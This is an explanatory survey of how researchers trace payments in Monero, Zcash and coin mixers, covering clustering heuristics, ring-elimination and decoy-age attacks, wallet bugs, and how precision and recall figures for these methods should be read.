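# Machine learning and the tracing of private cryptocurrency payments

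## What do private cryptocurrencies hide, and what counts as deanonymizing them?

A cryptocurrency is digital money that people can pass to one another without a bank. A network of computers keeps a shared record of every payment, the blockchain, and checks each new payment against it so that nobody can spend the same coin twice. Anyone can read Bitcoin's blockchain, but private cryptocurrencies such as Monero and Zcash encrypt or disguise parts of theirs. Mixing services, or mixers, try to hide who paid whom on a transparent blockchain like Bitcoin's by pooling many people's coins. Deanonymization means linking a payment to its true source, its destination or a real person.

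### What a public ledger gives away

Bitcoin users hold coins at addresses, strings of characters that carry no name, and one user can create any number of them. Early designers often took such pseudonyms for strong anonymity, an assumption that measurement has since refuted, according to the survey *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026). Three invented payments are enough to see why (fees left out):

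1. Address U sends 3 coins to address W.
2. Address V sends 4 coins to address X.
3. A single transaction spends the coins at W and X together. It sends 6 coins to address Y, which a charity has printed on its website, and 1 coin to address Z, which has never appeared before.

Anyone can see the addresses, amounts, times and route from U and V to the charity, but has to guess which addresses share an owner. Spending from an address requires its private key, so W and X probably have the same owner. The coin that went to Z looks like change, since Bitcoin software commonly returns a payer's surplus to a fresh address. If both guesses are right, W, X and Z form one cluster, whose unnamed owner received 7 coins, gave away 6 and kept 1. If V belongs to an employer paying a salary, the employer now knows about the donation and the other income.

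Both conclusions rest on heuristics, which are hand-made rules for linking transactions. Researchers call these two the multi-input rule and the change-address rule. They are often right, but they are not proof. Two friends may have combined their coins in the third payment, or Z may belong to a second recipient. In *An Empirical Analysis of Anonymity in Zcash*, Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues (2018) used the multi-input rule to cluster addresses, but left a change rule out of their general analysis because they feared false matches.

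### Monero

Monero grew out of a design that van Saberhagen (2013) proposed in *CryptoNote v 2.0* to remedy Bitcoin's openness. Monero uses separate mechanisms to disguise the recipient, the coin spent and, since 2017, the amount.

One-time addresses, also known as stealth addresses, protect the recipient. Bob publishes a single address made of two public keys, A and B, and keeps the matching private keys a and b. To pay him, Alice picks a random number r and computes a fresh destination

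P = H(rA)G + B,

where G is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve and H is a hash function, which scrambles its input into an unpredictable number. She attaches R = rG to the transaction. Since A = aG, Bob can compute aR, which equals rA, and so recognize P as his own. He can also derive the private key that spends it, H(aR) + b. An observer who sees only P and R can do neither. Alice's next payment to Bob uses a new r and lands at an address with no visible relation to the first.

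Ring signatures hide which coin Bob later spends. His wallet lists that coin among 15 decoys, which are coins from earlier transactions that he is not spending. Its signature proves that he holds the key to one of the 16 without revealing which. To prevent him from spending the same coin twice, the signature also includes a key image, a value computed from the coin's private key that nobody can trace back to the coin. A second attempt to spend the coin would produce the same key image, and the network would reject the payment.

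The original protocol made amounts public. Noether and Mackenzie showed in *Ring Confidential Transactions* how to build a commitment into the ring signature. A commitment hides an amount but still lets the network check that a transaction's inputs and outputs balance.

If the three payments above had been made on Monero, a reader of the ledger would see 16 candidate coins for each coin spent, one-time addresses for the recipients and no amounts. Most tracing research on Monero concerns the list of candidates, called the ring, because it is short and public. Monero's developers plan to replace rings with full-chain membership proofs (FCMP++), which would hide each spend among all eligible coins on the chain, but an audit proposal from April 2026 gives no launch date, according to EconoTimes' *Monero's FCMP++ Privacy Plan Would Replace Ring Signatures*.

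### Zcash

Zcash began as a modified copy of Bitcoin's code and has two kinds of address. Transparent addresses work like Bitcoin's. Shielded addresses belong to the shielded pool, the part of the system that encrypts the sender, recipient and amount.

The pool uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A Zcash payer proves that the coin exists in the pool, that they hold its secret key and that the amounts balance, without showing which coin it is. A one-time token called the nullifier prevents double spending, much as Monero's key image does. Any coin previously created in the pool could be the one spent, so the possible coins are potentially far more numerous than the 16 in a Monero ring.

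That strength applies only to payments that stay inside the shielded pool. Kappos and colleagues distinguish four kinds of transaction by where the money starts and ends. A transparent-to-transparent payment is as public as a Bitcoin payment. A payment into the pool shows the sending address and the amount, and a payment out shows the receiving address and the amount. Only a shielded-to-shielded payment hides both addresses and the amount. Someone who deposits an unusual sum and withdraws the same sum an hour later gains little privacy, even though the cryptography is sound, because an observer can link the two payments by their amount and timing.

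Zcash's shielded coins are also spread over more than one pool. The current pool, Ironwood, opened on 28 July 2026, and its predecessor, Orchard, now allows only withdrawals, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026). A flaw in Orchard that could have let someone counterfeit coins prompted the change. According to Zodl's *What is the Ironwood shielded pool?*, coins already in Orchard stay there until their owners move them.

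### Mixers

In the simplest mixers, which are custodial, customers send coins to an operator, who pays them out from the pooled deposits. Outsiders can see the deposits and payouts but not which payout belongs to which deposit. The operator does know, and may keep logs or cooperate with the authorities, as Wu and Bear (2026) point out in *Crypto privacy after sanctions*.

CoinJoin, a technique for Bitcoin, needs no custodian. Several users build one joint transaction, each contributing coins and each receiving an output of the same agreed size. The ledger shows all the inputs and outputs, but because the outputs are equal, their amounts don't reveal who received which. CoinJoin also defeats the multi-input rule, which would wrongly assign all the inputs to one owner. Leftover change can reduce this privacy, since its distinctive amounts may link it to particular inputs.

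Tornado Cash, launched in August 2019, replaced the operator with a smart contract, a program that runs on the Ethereum blockchain. Users deposit a fixed amount and receive a secret note. To withdraw the money later to a fresh address, they submit a zero-knowledge proof that they hold a valid, unused note. Wu and Bear explain that if 1,000 people have each deposited 1 unit of Ethereum's currency, a withdrawal could plausibly belong to any of them. Tornado Cash is no longer the most used system of this kind on Ethereum. Wu and Bear found that Railgun, which screens deposits against blacklists, had about 70% of the transactions in 2025 and Tornado Cash had 25%.

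| Design | Source of the payment | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin; Zcash transparent addresses | Visible | Visible address | Visible |
| Monero | One of 16 listed coins | One-time address | Hidden |
| Zcash, inside the shielded pool | Any earlier coin in the pool | Hidden | Hidden |
| Custodial mixer | Known to the operator | Visible payout address | Visible |
| CoinJoin | One or more of the joint inputs | Visible address | Visible, with equal outputs |
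| Tornado Cash | Any earlier deposit of the same size | Visible withdrawal address | Fixed and visible |

### Untraceability and unlinkability

The terms "untraceability" and "unlinkability" recur in this literature, but authors do not always use them in the same way. Van Saberhagen defined untraceability to mean that all possible senders of a transaction are equally probable, and unlinkability to mean that nobody can prove that two payments went to the same person. Monero uses ring signatures for untraceability and one-time addresses for unlinkability.

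*A Transaction-Level Model for Blockchain Privacy*, by Wicht, Wang and colleagues, keeps the same definition of untraceability but widens unlinkability to cover any two coins an observer might try to connect, on the sending or the receiving side. Under these definitions, CoinJoin and Tornado Cash offer unlinkability but not untraceability, because each transaction openly shows which coins it consumes and the mixing only obscures how those coins relate to others.

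Anonymity and unlinkability depend on what the attacker knows. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, define both from the attacker's perspective and assume that the attacker forgets nothing. This assumption suits a blockchain because the record is permanent. A payment that can't be traced this year may be traced later with a better method or a leaked database, and its sender cannot delete it from the chain.

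### How large is the crowd?

The anonymity set is the group of possible senders, coins or deposits among which the true one is hidden. Developers often quote its size, which is 16 for a Monero ring and 1,000 in the Tornado Cash example. The size is a fair measure of anonymity only if every member is equally likely to be the true one.

If five candidate coins each have a 20% chance of being the real one, an observer's best guess is right 20% of the time. If timing information makes one coin 60% likely and leaves the other four at 10% each, the best guess is right 60% of the time, even though the set still has five members.

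Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, proposed to measure the difference by entropy:

S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of candidate i. The result is the number of bits of information that an attacker still lacks. Five equal candidates give 2.32 bits and the lopsided five give 1.77. Raising 2 to the power of S turns bits back into a head count, so the lopsided set is worth about 3.4 equal candidates. That is its effective size.

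Even the effective size can overstate anonymity. A set worth 3.4 equal candidates suggests that the best guess should succeed about 29% of the time, but in this example it succeeds 60% of the time. Entropy averages over the whole distribution, while a user whose coin stands out cares mostly about the most likely candidates. Pfitzmann and Hansen similarly note that adding users to a system and spreading their activity evenly can raise its average anonymity as far as one likes without improving it for the few "likely suspects". It is therefore worth checking whether a published figure is a nominal size, an effective size or the success rate of the best guess.

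### Ruling out, guessing and naming

News reports tend to describe any success against a private coin as "cracking" it. The word covers results of very different strength.

The weakest form of deanonymization is ruling out some of the coins a payment could have spent. Wicht and colleagues give an example with three payments. The first two each list coins 1 and 2 as possible sources, and the third lists coins 1, 2 and 3. Nobody can spend a coin twice, so the first two payments must use up coins 1 and 2, and the third must have spent coin 3. Elimination identifies the third payment's coin with certainty, but the first two payments remain ambiguous, and in most cases elimination leaves several candidates.

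A second kind of result is a guess at which coin is the most likely source. Monero (2025) reported that an observer who knows how long people typically hold coins before spending them could pick the real one in a ring of 16 about once in 4.2 tries, versus once in 16 by chance. The project compares this to always betting on the favorite in a horse race. The guess doesn't rule out the other 15 coins, and it is wrong most of the time. An observer who guesses in four rings will be right about once on average, but usually won't learn which guess was correct.

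Such errors compound. If the guesses are independent, following money back through three Monero payments at those odds gives the correct trail about 1.3% of the time. A guess that would be a useful hint about a single payment is therefore close to worthless for reconstructing someone's finances, unless other evidence supports it.

Naming a person is a separate step, because ledgers do not contain names. Kappos and colleagues identified businesses by opening accounts at large exchanges and making small deposits, which revealed some of the exchanges' addresses. They then applied each exchange's label to every address in the same cluster. Private individuals are usually named through customer records or network data, which lie outside the ledger. Even if the link between a Tornado Cash deposit and a withdrawal is certain, it may connect only two pseudonyms. Conversely, an exchange may know who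 withdrew some Monero but not where it went next.

"Deanonymized" thus needs an object (source, destination or person) and a degree of confidence before it says much.

### How researchers check a tracing method

Heuristics for mixers follow the same logic as those for Bitcoin. *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) uses three rules. The first links deposits and withdrawals that share an address, the second links those connected by other transactions, and the third matches deposits to withdrawals in chronological order. Each rule is written by a person and can be disputed by others.

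Machine learning instead derives the rule from examples. A program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit cases with known answers, then scores new cases. Wicht and colleagues suggest that this could fit their model if each candidate coin gets a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights for one payment adding up to 1. The two approaches can also be combined. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compares clusters from ordinary heuristics, from a graph neural network (a model that learns from the pattern of connections between addresses), and from a hybrid in which the network corrects the heuristic.

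Any such comparison needs ground truth, meaning cases whose real links the researcher knows. The Bitcoin comparison used labels for whether pairs of addresses belong to the same entity. Private coins are designed to hide such links, so ground truth for them is scarce. Monero's best-known ground truth comes from its first three years, when safeguards were weak enough for researchers to work out many real spends. Stronger rules in 2017 ended that, and spending habits have changed since, so a method that does well on the old data may do worse on today's payments.

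The check measures precision, the share of claimed links that are right, and recall, the share of true links that the method finds. Suppose a researcher knows the true deposit behind each of 200 withdrawals. A method that claims 40 links and gets 30 right has a precision of 75% and a recall of 15%. A second method names a deposit for all 200 withdrawals and gets 60 right, so its precision and recall are both 30%. An investigator looking for leads might prefer the second method. An exchange deciding whether to freeze an account should prefer the first, since 70% of the links claimed by the second are wrong.

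A method's measured accuracy also depends on what researchers count. When a method sorts addresses into clusters, they often score pairs of addresses, and Wicht and colleagues show that the effect of one mistake can then vary greatly with cluster size. One wrong address in a cluster of three leaves only one of the three pairs correct, while one in a cluster of 100 leaves 98% of the pairs correct. The address's owner is wrongly accused in both cases. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* samples at most five labeled pairs from each transaction's graph so that large transactions don't dominate the result.

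Many studies of mixers have no ground truth and report coverage, the share of withdrawals that their rules could match to a deposit. Coverage is an upper bound on recall, since some of the matches may be wrong, and it does not measure precision.

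## How far has Monero been traced from its ledger?

For most payments from Monero's first three years, anyone with a copy of the blockchain can work out which coin the payer spent. This is rarely possible for payments made since 2017, although an informed guess is still more accurate than a random one. Monero's privacy improved in steps, as researchers published weaknesses and developers fixed them.

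In this section, deanonymization means linking a payment to the coin it spent. Monero has protected recipients and amounts better than it has protected this link. In *An Empirical Analysis of Monero Cross-Chain Traceability*, Hinteregger and Haslhofer (2018) knew of no method that defeats one-time addresses or hidden amounts.

Knowing which coin a payment spent can help an attacker identify the payer from other records. *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain* (Möser, Soska and colleagues, 2017) describes a customer, Alice, who buys Monero at an exchange that knows her identity and later makes a sensitive payment to a merchant under a pseudonym. An attacker obtains the exchange's record of her withdrawal and the merchant's record of the payment through hacking, seizure or collusion. One-time addresses hide that both records belong to Alice, so the attacker has to connect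 them by showing that the payment spent the coin she withdrew.

### Chain reactions

Early Monero let users choose how many decoys to include, and many chose none because smaller transactions cost less in fees. By April 2017, 64% of all the coins that users had spent had gone out in a ring with no decoys. Those payers gave up their own privacy and also weakened other people's. Vijayakumaran (2023), in *Analysis of CryptoNote Transaction Graphs Using the Dulmage-Mendelsohn Decomposition*, illustrates the problem with three rings:

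- Ring 1 lists coin A.
- Ring 2 lists coins A and B.
- Ring 3 lists coins A, B, C and D.

The coin spent in ring 1 must be A. Nobody can spend a coin twice, so A is a decoy in ring 2, and the coin spent there must be B. Both A and B are then decoys in ring 3, which leaves C and D. One careless payment has revealed which coin a second payer spent and cut a third payer's candidates from four to two.

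The order of the payments makes no difference. The payer behind ring 2 may have acted before ring 1 existed, when they could not have known that somebody would later visibly spend A. Monero's software made the problem worse by picking decoys without checking whether their owners had already visibly spent them.

Two groups, Kumar, Fischer and colleagues and Möser and colleagues, independently measured this chain reaction in 2017. Möser's group repeated the elimination until it yielded nothing new, and identified the coin actually spent in 63% of the 6.3 million rings with at least one decoy. These identifications are deductions rather than guesses, since they rely only on the network's ban on double spending.

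Extra decoys protected users less than they might have hoped. Before March 2016, elimination solved 89% of the rings with a single decoy. Over the whole period, it solved nearly a quarter of the rings with ten or more decoys, whose owners presumably cared about privacy. A transaction can spend several coins, each with its own ring, and one solved ring may be enough to link the transaction to a user. The share of transactions with at least one solved ring stayed above 80% even after Monero banned rings without decoys.

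That ban, which required at least two decoys per ring, took effect on 23 March 2016. Monero's researchers had recommended it after warning about chain reactions, and one of their simulations predicted a quick recovery. The share of solvable rings fell from 95% in March 2016 to 20% in January 2017, but wallets kept choosing decoys from among old coins that their owners had visibly spent.

RingCT, the upgrade that hides amounts, stopped the chain reaction in January 2017. A RingCT ring can list only coins created under RingCT. Because the minimum was already in force, nobody had ever spent one of those coins without decoys, so nothing could start a chain reaction. Möser and colleagues stress that this timing, not the hiding of amounts, gave the protection.

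### Betting on the newest coin

When elimination failed to identify the real coin in a ring, an observer in early 2017 could usually guess it by picking the newest. People tend to spend money soon after they receive it, but Monero's wallets at first drew decoys evenly from all earlier coins of the same denomination, and from January 2016 they favored newer coins only mildly.

Möser and colleagues checked this guess against the rings they had solved by elimination and found it right 92% of the time. They recognized that this figure was too flattering. Elimination tends to succeed on rings with old decoys, and old decoys also make it easier to pick out a recent real coin. To correct for the overlap, they simulated payments, taking the ages of real coins from solved rings and choosing decoys by Monero's own rules. The simulation suggested that the guess would succeed in at least 60% of the unsolved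 rings. Weighting the two groups by size gives

0.63 × 92% + 0.37 × 60% ≈ 80%.

The 80% is an estimate for all rings with decoys, including those that elimination could already solve. It assumes that people whose rings remained unsolved waited about as long before spending as everyone else.

In a small experiment with their own wallets, the researchers found that the newest-coin guess became less accurate the longer they waited before spending a coin. It was right 95% of the time when they waited 30 minutes on average, 90% at four hours and 42% at one day, though the one-day figure comes from only 12 payments.

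Developers responded by making decoys younger. From December 2016, wallets drew about a quarter of them from the previous five days. In September 2017 the share rose to half and the window narrowed, partly on advice from a draft of Möser and colleagues' paper. In October 2018 wallets began to draw decoy ages from a smooth curve modeled on real spending. Rings grew over the same years, as Monero's *Roadmap*, Hinteregger and Haslhofer, and Hammad and Victor (2024), in *Monero Traceability Heuristics*, record:

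| Date | Smallest ring allowed | Other change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 3 | |
| January 2017 | 3 | RingCT available |
| September 2017 | 5 | RingCT required; more decoys from recent days |
| Spring 2018 | 7 | |
| October 2018 | 11 (same for everyone) | Decoy ages follow a smooth curve |
| August 2022 | 16 (same for everyone) | |

A uniform ring size also helps privacy, because when users could choose the size, an unusual choice might have marked several payments as one person's.

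### Elimination taken to its limit

A chain reaction needs a ring with only one possible coin to start it. Yu, Au and colleagues showed in 2019 that elimination can also work without one. Vijayakumaran gives an example with four rings:

- Ring 1 lists coins A, B and C.
- Ring 2 lists coins B and C.
- Ring 3 lists coins A and C.
- Ring 4 lists coins A, B, C and D.

Rings 1, 2 and 3 together list only coins A, B and C, and a different coin must have been spent in each ring. That accounts for all three coins, so the coin spent in ring 4 must be D.

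Yu and colleagues call A, B and C a closed set, meaning a group of n coins that together make up the entire contents of n rings. They proved that finding every closed set reveals as much as trying every possible assignment of coins to rings, which is everything an observer can deduce with certainty from the ring lists. The number of combinations to check doubles with each additional ring, so they used an approximation that finds all closed sets of up to five coins but can miss larger ones.

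In 2023, Vijayakumaran removed the approximation by using the Dulmage-Mendelsohn decomposition, a mathematical method from 1958. The method is applied to a graph of coins and key images, one key image for each ring, in which a line joins a coin to a key image if the ring lists that coin. In any possible history of the ledger, each key image is matched to one of the coins it is joined to, and no two key images share a coin. This is called a maximum matching. The decomposition identifies the lines that belong to no maximum matching. The coin on such a line is a decoy in that ring, as coin A is in ring 4 of the example. If only one line to a key image remains, its coin is the true source.

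This computation took four hours on Monero's RingCT payments up to January 2022, compared with 64 hours for the approximation.

On the blockchain up to March 2018, the exact method solved about 16.3 million rings, only 341 more than the approximation. Three quarters of the solved rings had no decoys, and the method solved none of the 4.3 million RingCT rings.

Vijayakumaran then examined 40.4 million RingCT rings, up to January 2022, and found only one closed set. It consisted of five coins that another research team had planted in December 2017 to demonstrate the idea, spending each with the other four as decoys. Only 25 later rings included one of those coins, and ruling it out removed a single candidate from each ring.

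Because the method is exhaustive, this null result shows that no other analysis of the same ring lists could have traced any ordinary RingCT payment from that period with certainty. It does not rule out guessing the source of a payment, or deducing it with additional information.

### Coins spent on two blockchains

Copies of Monero supplied some additional information. Monero's developers upgrade it through hard forks, which are rule changes that older software rejects. If some people keep the old rules or prefer different ones, the blockchain splits into two that share a history up to that point. Anyone who held coins before the split can spend them on both.

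Spending the same coin on both chains is risky because a key image depends only on the coin. If Alice does this, the same key image appears on both chains, each time with a different ring. Suppose her ring lists coins A, D, E and F on one chain and A, E, F and G on the other. The real coin must be in both rings, so D and G are decoys. If the rings had only A in common, A would have to be the coin she spent.

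Hinteregger and Haslhofer applied this comparison to Monero and two forks from spring 2018. They solved 73,321 (4.7%) of 1.57 million rings on Monero between April and August of that year. Without the forks, they could have solved 1.6%. They concluded that Monero was "currently mostly immune to known passive attack vectors", which require only reading the ledger.

They also found that guessing that the newest coin was the one spent no longer did better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it appears, as they acknowledge. Most of the spends they could check were known from the forks, and a coin that exists on two chains must be older than the split. Their sample therefore underrepresented quickly spent coins, on which the guess works best.

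Forks looked even less important in later data. Vijayakumaran combined the exact method with data from four forks and solved 63,060 of the 40.4 million RingCT rings, about one in 640. Two of the forks were accidental, short-lived chains extended by miners who were late to upgrade. The risk from a fork depends on how many people claim their coins on it, and Hinteregger and Haslhofer warned that a more popular fork could expose many more payments.

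### A wallet bug and other partial leaks

A programming error exposed far more modern payments than the forks did. Monero locks every new coin for ten blocks, about 20 minutes. In several popular wallets, the code for choosing decoys was off by one, so it never picked a coin exactly ten blocks old. If a ring contained one coin of that age, it was almost certainly the one being spent, so the error exposed people who spent their money as soon as it unlocked.

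The error entered the code in April 2019, or possibly October 2018, and went unnoticed until developers fixed it on 10 April 2023. Hammad and Victor, researchers at the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, used it to identify the source of 1.37 million spends.

Hammad and Victor's evidence that these identifications are right comes mostly from a test network. In a dataset another researcher had built there to test machine-learning attacks, 92,954 rings contained exactly one ten-block-old coin, and it was the real one in all but two. On the live blockchain, elimination had already revealed the source of only three of the identified spends. The rule was right about all three, but that is too small a sample to prove much. It also matched 3,112 coins to more than one ring, which cannot be correct because a coin can be spent only once. Hammad and Victor attribute these conflicts to the greater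 variety of wallets on the live network, where some software did not have the bug. They expect the true precision to be slightly below what they measured.

The same paper shows that precision figures can mislead. P2Pool, a group of miners who share their rewards, publishes which coins go to which miner. If every ring in a transaction lists a coin belonging to the same miner, a natural heuristic is to assume that those coins are the ones being spent. This heuristic has a precision of 94.6% when scored over all the labels it assigns to ring members, but it picked the wrong coin as the real one in all 142 cases where Hammad and Victor could check its pick.

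Both numbers are correct. Picking one coin in a ring of 16 as the real one labels the other 15 as decoys. A wrong pick makes two labels wrong but leaves the other 14 right, so a heuristic that never found the real coin could still score 87.5% by this measure. For tracing where money came from, the relevant measure is the precision on real spends alone.

Mining rewards can also help rule out some candidates. Most users never receive coins directly from mining, so such coins in their rings are probably decoys. Hammad and Victor consider this rule safe only with outside knowledge that the payer is not a miner. After applying all their heuristics, they found that the average ring in October 2023 still had more than 14 of its 16 candidates. This figure counts the remaining coins without considering whether some are more likely than others to be the one spent.

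*The Rise of Monero*, a summary TRM Labs wrote for its customers, similarly describes the bug as useless for tracing current payments and Monero as one of the most private cryptocurrencies. TRM Labs sells tracing services to government agencies, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate Monero's privacy.

These results concern observers who only read the ledger. An attacker can also flood the network with payments to themselves. Other people's wallets then choose the attacker's coins as decoys, and the attacker can rule them out. An attacker who owned half of the coins that wallets draw from could narrow a ring of 16 to about 8.5 candidates on average. *Toxic Decoys*, by Cachin and Wicht, analyzes a presumed attack of this kind in March 2024, which TRM Labs dates to 2023. Someone using the name AntiDarknet claimed responsibility, but TRM Labs could not confirm the claim, and it is not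 clear that the attacker meant to trace anyone.

### OSPEAD and the ages of coins

Developers modeled the smooth curve of 2018 on solved rings from Monero's first three years. By 2025 the network handled more than ten times as many transactions a day and the curve was out of date, but the 2017 repairs had left no new solved rings with which to update it.

Rucknium, a pseudonymous researcher at the Monero Research Lab, found a way around this. Donations from Monero's users funded the work. The method, OSPEAD (Optimal Static Parametric Estimation of Arbitrary Distributions), estimates how old real coins tend to be without identifying the real coin in any particular ring.

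Each ring holds one real coin and 15 decoys. Across all rings, the share of coins with a given age x is therefore a mixture:

f_ring(x) = (1/16) f_real(x) + (15/16) f_decoy(x).

An observer can count f_ring on the ledger and take f_decoy from the wallet's public code. The ages of real coins follow:

f_real(x) = 16 f_ring(x) − 15 f_decoy(x).

Suppose wallets draw 10% of their decoys from coins less than an hour old, but 11% of all ring members are that young. The excess must come from real coins, of which 16 × 11% − 15 × 10% = 26% are less than an hour old. This calculation multiplies any error in the 11% by 16. It also goes wrong if some wallets choose decoys differently. OSPEAD therefore first uses statistics to separate the rings made by standard wallets from those made by other software, then separates real coins from decoys.

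The ages tell an observer which coin in a ring to bet on. A coin is suspicious if its age is common among real spends and rare among decoys, so what counts is the ratio of the two. For a ring whose coins have ages x₁ to x₁₆,

P(coin i is real) = [f_real(xᵢ) / f_decoy(xᵢ)] ÷ Σⱼ [f_real(xⱼ) / f_decoy(xⱼ)].

The formula assumes that the wallet drew each decoy independently. In a ring of four coins, for example, the youngest might fall in the group above, with a ratio of 26% ÷ 10% = 2.6, and the others might have ratios of 1, 1 and 0.4. The ratios add up to 5, so the youngest coin has a 2.6 ÷ 5 = 52% chance of being real, compared with 25% for a blind guess. If the decoys' ages matched real spending exactly, every ratio would be 1 and the ages wouldn't help. Guessing the newest coin was a crude version of this rule, and it worked because Monero's early wallets chose so few recent decoys.

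Aeeneh and colleagues described the rule as a hypothetical attack in 2021. OSPEAD supplied the missing ages, and with them the best guess is right about once in 4.2 tries, or 24% of the time. This figure is an estimate from a statistical model, since hardly any modern spends have a known source to check it against. The ratios show which rings have a strong favorite, but not whether that favorite was the real coin.

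For a single payment, 24% is a real loss of privacy, but the chance of following a whole trail shrinks quickly. The figures below assume that the guesses are independent:

| Payments followed back | Blind guesses all right | Age-based guesses all right | At the 80% accuracy of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 4.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 18 | 64% |
| 3 | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 74 | 51% |
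| 5 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,307 | 33% |

An observer in 2017 who followed five payments could expect to get the whole trail right a third of the time, compared with less than 0.1% of the time for someone using OSPEAD's ages.

The assumption of independence may not hold. Suppose the guess is right 90% of the time for a tenth of users, whose habits are very regular, and 16.5% of the time for everyone else. The average is still 24%. But if one randomly chosen user makes three payments in a row between their own wallets, the chance of getting all three right is 7.7%, instead of the 1.3% expected under independence. Nearly all of that risk falls on the people with regular habits. Real trails usually pass through several people, which weakens the effect, but the average success rate may still understate the danger to a predictable user.

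Monero's announcement in April 2025 pointed out that the usefulness of a guess of this quality depends on an attacker's standard of evidence. Such a guess would not establish where a coin came from, but it could help an investigator decide which leads to pursue first, or add weight to other evidence. The announcement advised users with "extreme threat models" to take the finding into account.

Although OSPEAD's estimate of ages can help an observer, the obvious repair is to use the same estimate to choose the ages of decoys. A hard fork would be the safest way to deploy this, but it is disruptive, and the developers expected their next one to remove rings altogether. *Roadmap* still lists OSPEAD among upcoming features.

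### What FCMP++ would change

FCMP++ would remove the list of candidates. A payment would instead be hidden among more than 100 million coins, by the count of Monero.how, a community newsletter. Cachin and Wicht rate proofs over a whole ledger as strictly more private than rings.

The privacy gain comes as much from removing the list of decoys as from increasing the number of coins that could be the one spent. Chain-reaction and closed-set attacks need overlapping rings. The ten-block bug and the age ratio both depend on software choosing decoys that differ from the real coin, which cannot happen when there are no decoys.

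People would still tend to spend coins soon after receiving them, and an observer would still know it. But if half of all payments used coins less than an hour old, and 1,000 such coins existed at the time, the observer's best guess at which coin a payment spent would be right once in 2,000 tries. A ring, by contrast, may contain only one or two coins of that age.

Rings already on the blockchain would keep their present weaknesses. Unspent coins from the ring era would gain the new protection when their owners spend them.

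FCMP++ replaces only the part of Monero that hides the source of a payment, as EconoTimes notes. Exchanges and merchants would keep their customer records, and the network connections wallets use to send payments could still leak information.

The fork would also end a feature that makes transactions unusually easy to recognize, the option to lock a payment until a chosen date. Berman announced in *Deprecating Monero's Custom Transaction Unlock Time* on 10 May 2026 that the network would reject new transactions with these locks once FCMP++ is active.

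On 9 July 2026, wallstreetONLINE's *Monero Prognose im Juli 2026 nach dem FCMP++-Upgrade* (2026) wrongly reported that the FCMP++ fork had already enlarged Monero's anonymity set in the first quarter of the year. In February, Monero.how had given the middle of 2026 as the target for the fork, and Berman wrote in May that no date had been set.

Further testing did begin that spring. Ergin reported in COINTURK NEWS that a second public test network opened on 6 May. The developers also want outside specialists to review the code before it goes live. In *FCMP++ Integration Audit*, j-berman (2026) asked the community for 500 units of Monero's currency, then worth about $150,000, to pay for a three-phase review covering the cryptography, the data structure that holds the coins, and the network's rules for accepting payments. Donors funded the proposal, but no phase was complete by June.

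The next announcement on Monero's *Blog* after Berman's, on 8 September, was about a redesigned website. On 20 October, EconoTimes reported that FCMP++ was not active on the live network and that the project's upgrade milestone had no due date.

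## How far have payments through Zcash and mixers been traced?

Zcash's shielded pool and most mixers hide what happens inside them, but deposits and withdrawals remain visible. Researchers therefore try to match the two using amounts, timing and addresses that appear in both. In this section, deanonymization means linking a withdrawal to the deposit that funded it, which identifies the source of the funds but not a person.

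Published studies have linked from about one withdrawal in twenty to more than two thirds of the money withdrawn. The higher figures depend on a few large users with rigid habits, or on a matching rule that the study did not test against known cases.

### Five deposits and five withdrawals

Suppose a pool accepts any amount and lets its users split, combine and pass on coins inside it. An observer sees these entries and exits (fees left out):

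| Time | Deposit | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 10 coins from address A | |
| 9:30 | 3.7214 coins from address B | |
| 10:00 | 4 coins from address C | |
| 10:10 | | 3.7214 coins to address P |
| 10:20 | 4 coins from address D | |
| 11:00 | 6 coins from address E | |
| 11:30 | | 6 coins to address Q |
| 12:00 | | 4 coins to address A |
| 13:00 | | 4 coins to address R |
| 14:00 | | 4 coins to address S |

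The withdrawal to P is the easiest to match because only B deposited 3.7214 coins, and two strangers are unlikely to choose the same unusual amount within an hour. Address A appears among both the deposits and the withdrawals, so its owner has probably taken back 4 of the 10 coins. Matching by amount alone would have suggested C or D instead.

C and D each deposited 4 coins, and R and S each received 4. An observer who assumes that people withdraw in the order they deposited would link R to C and S to D. If D's owner withdrew first, both links are wrong.

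Matching the withdrawal to Q with E's deposit could be a mistake, though it seems as clear as the match for P because E made the only deposit of 6 coins, half an hour earlier. A's owner may have split the 10 coins inside the pool and sent 6 to Q and 4 back to A, while E's coins never left. The match with E would then be wrong, but nothing on the ledger would rule it out. The withdrawals to Q and A add up to A's deposit, which is a clue but could be a coincidence.

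Suppose an observer links P to B, Q to E and the later withdrawal at A to A's own deposit, but leaves R and S unlinked. Two of the three links are correct, which gives a precision of 67%. The observer has found two of the five true links, which gives a recall of 40%.

### Round trips, founders and miners in Zcash

*On the linkability of Zcash transactions* (Quesnelle, 2017) searched Zcash's blockchain up to October 2017 for round trips, in which an amount entered the shielded pool and exactly the same amount later left it. It counted a pair only if no other deposit and withdrawal matched at that amount. It found 10,075 round trips, which carried 31.5% of all coins that had entered the pool.

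By the counts in the paper's table, 93% of them took less than two hours and 96% less than a day, although the text gives the 96% figure for two hours. Zcash amounts run to eight decimal places, so Quesnelle considered an exact match within a few hours strong evidence of a link, but warned that some matches may be coincidences, like the one between E and Q.

Large deposits were especially easy to match. Of the 250 largest, 236 were part of a round trip. Many came from mining pools, which sent their miners' joint earnings through the shielded pool before paying each member. The round trip revealed where these payments came from, though members who wanted to keep their mining private may have thought the shielded address hid it.

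Kappos and colleagues used data up to January 2018 to study who was using the pool. At the time, Zcash's rules required every new coin to pass through the pool before anyone could spend it, so the main users were miners and Zcash's founders, who received a fifth of all new coins. The researchers could link 13.3% of the value by looking only for addresses that had both deposited and withdrawn, and they could link much more by studying users' habits.

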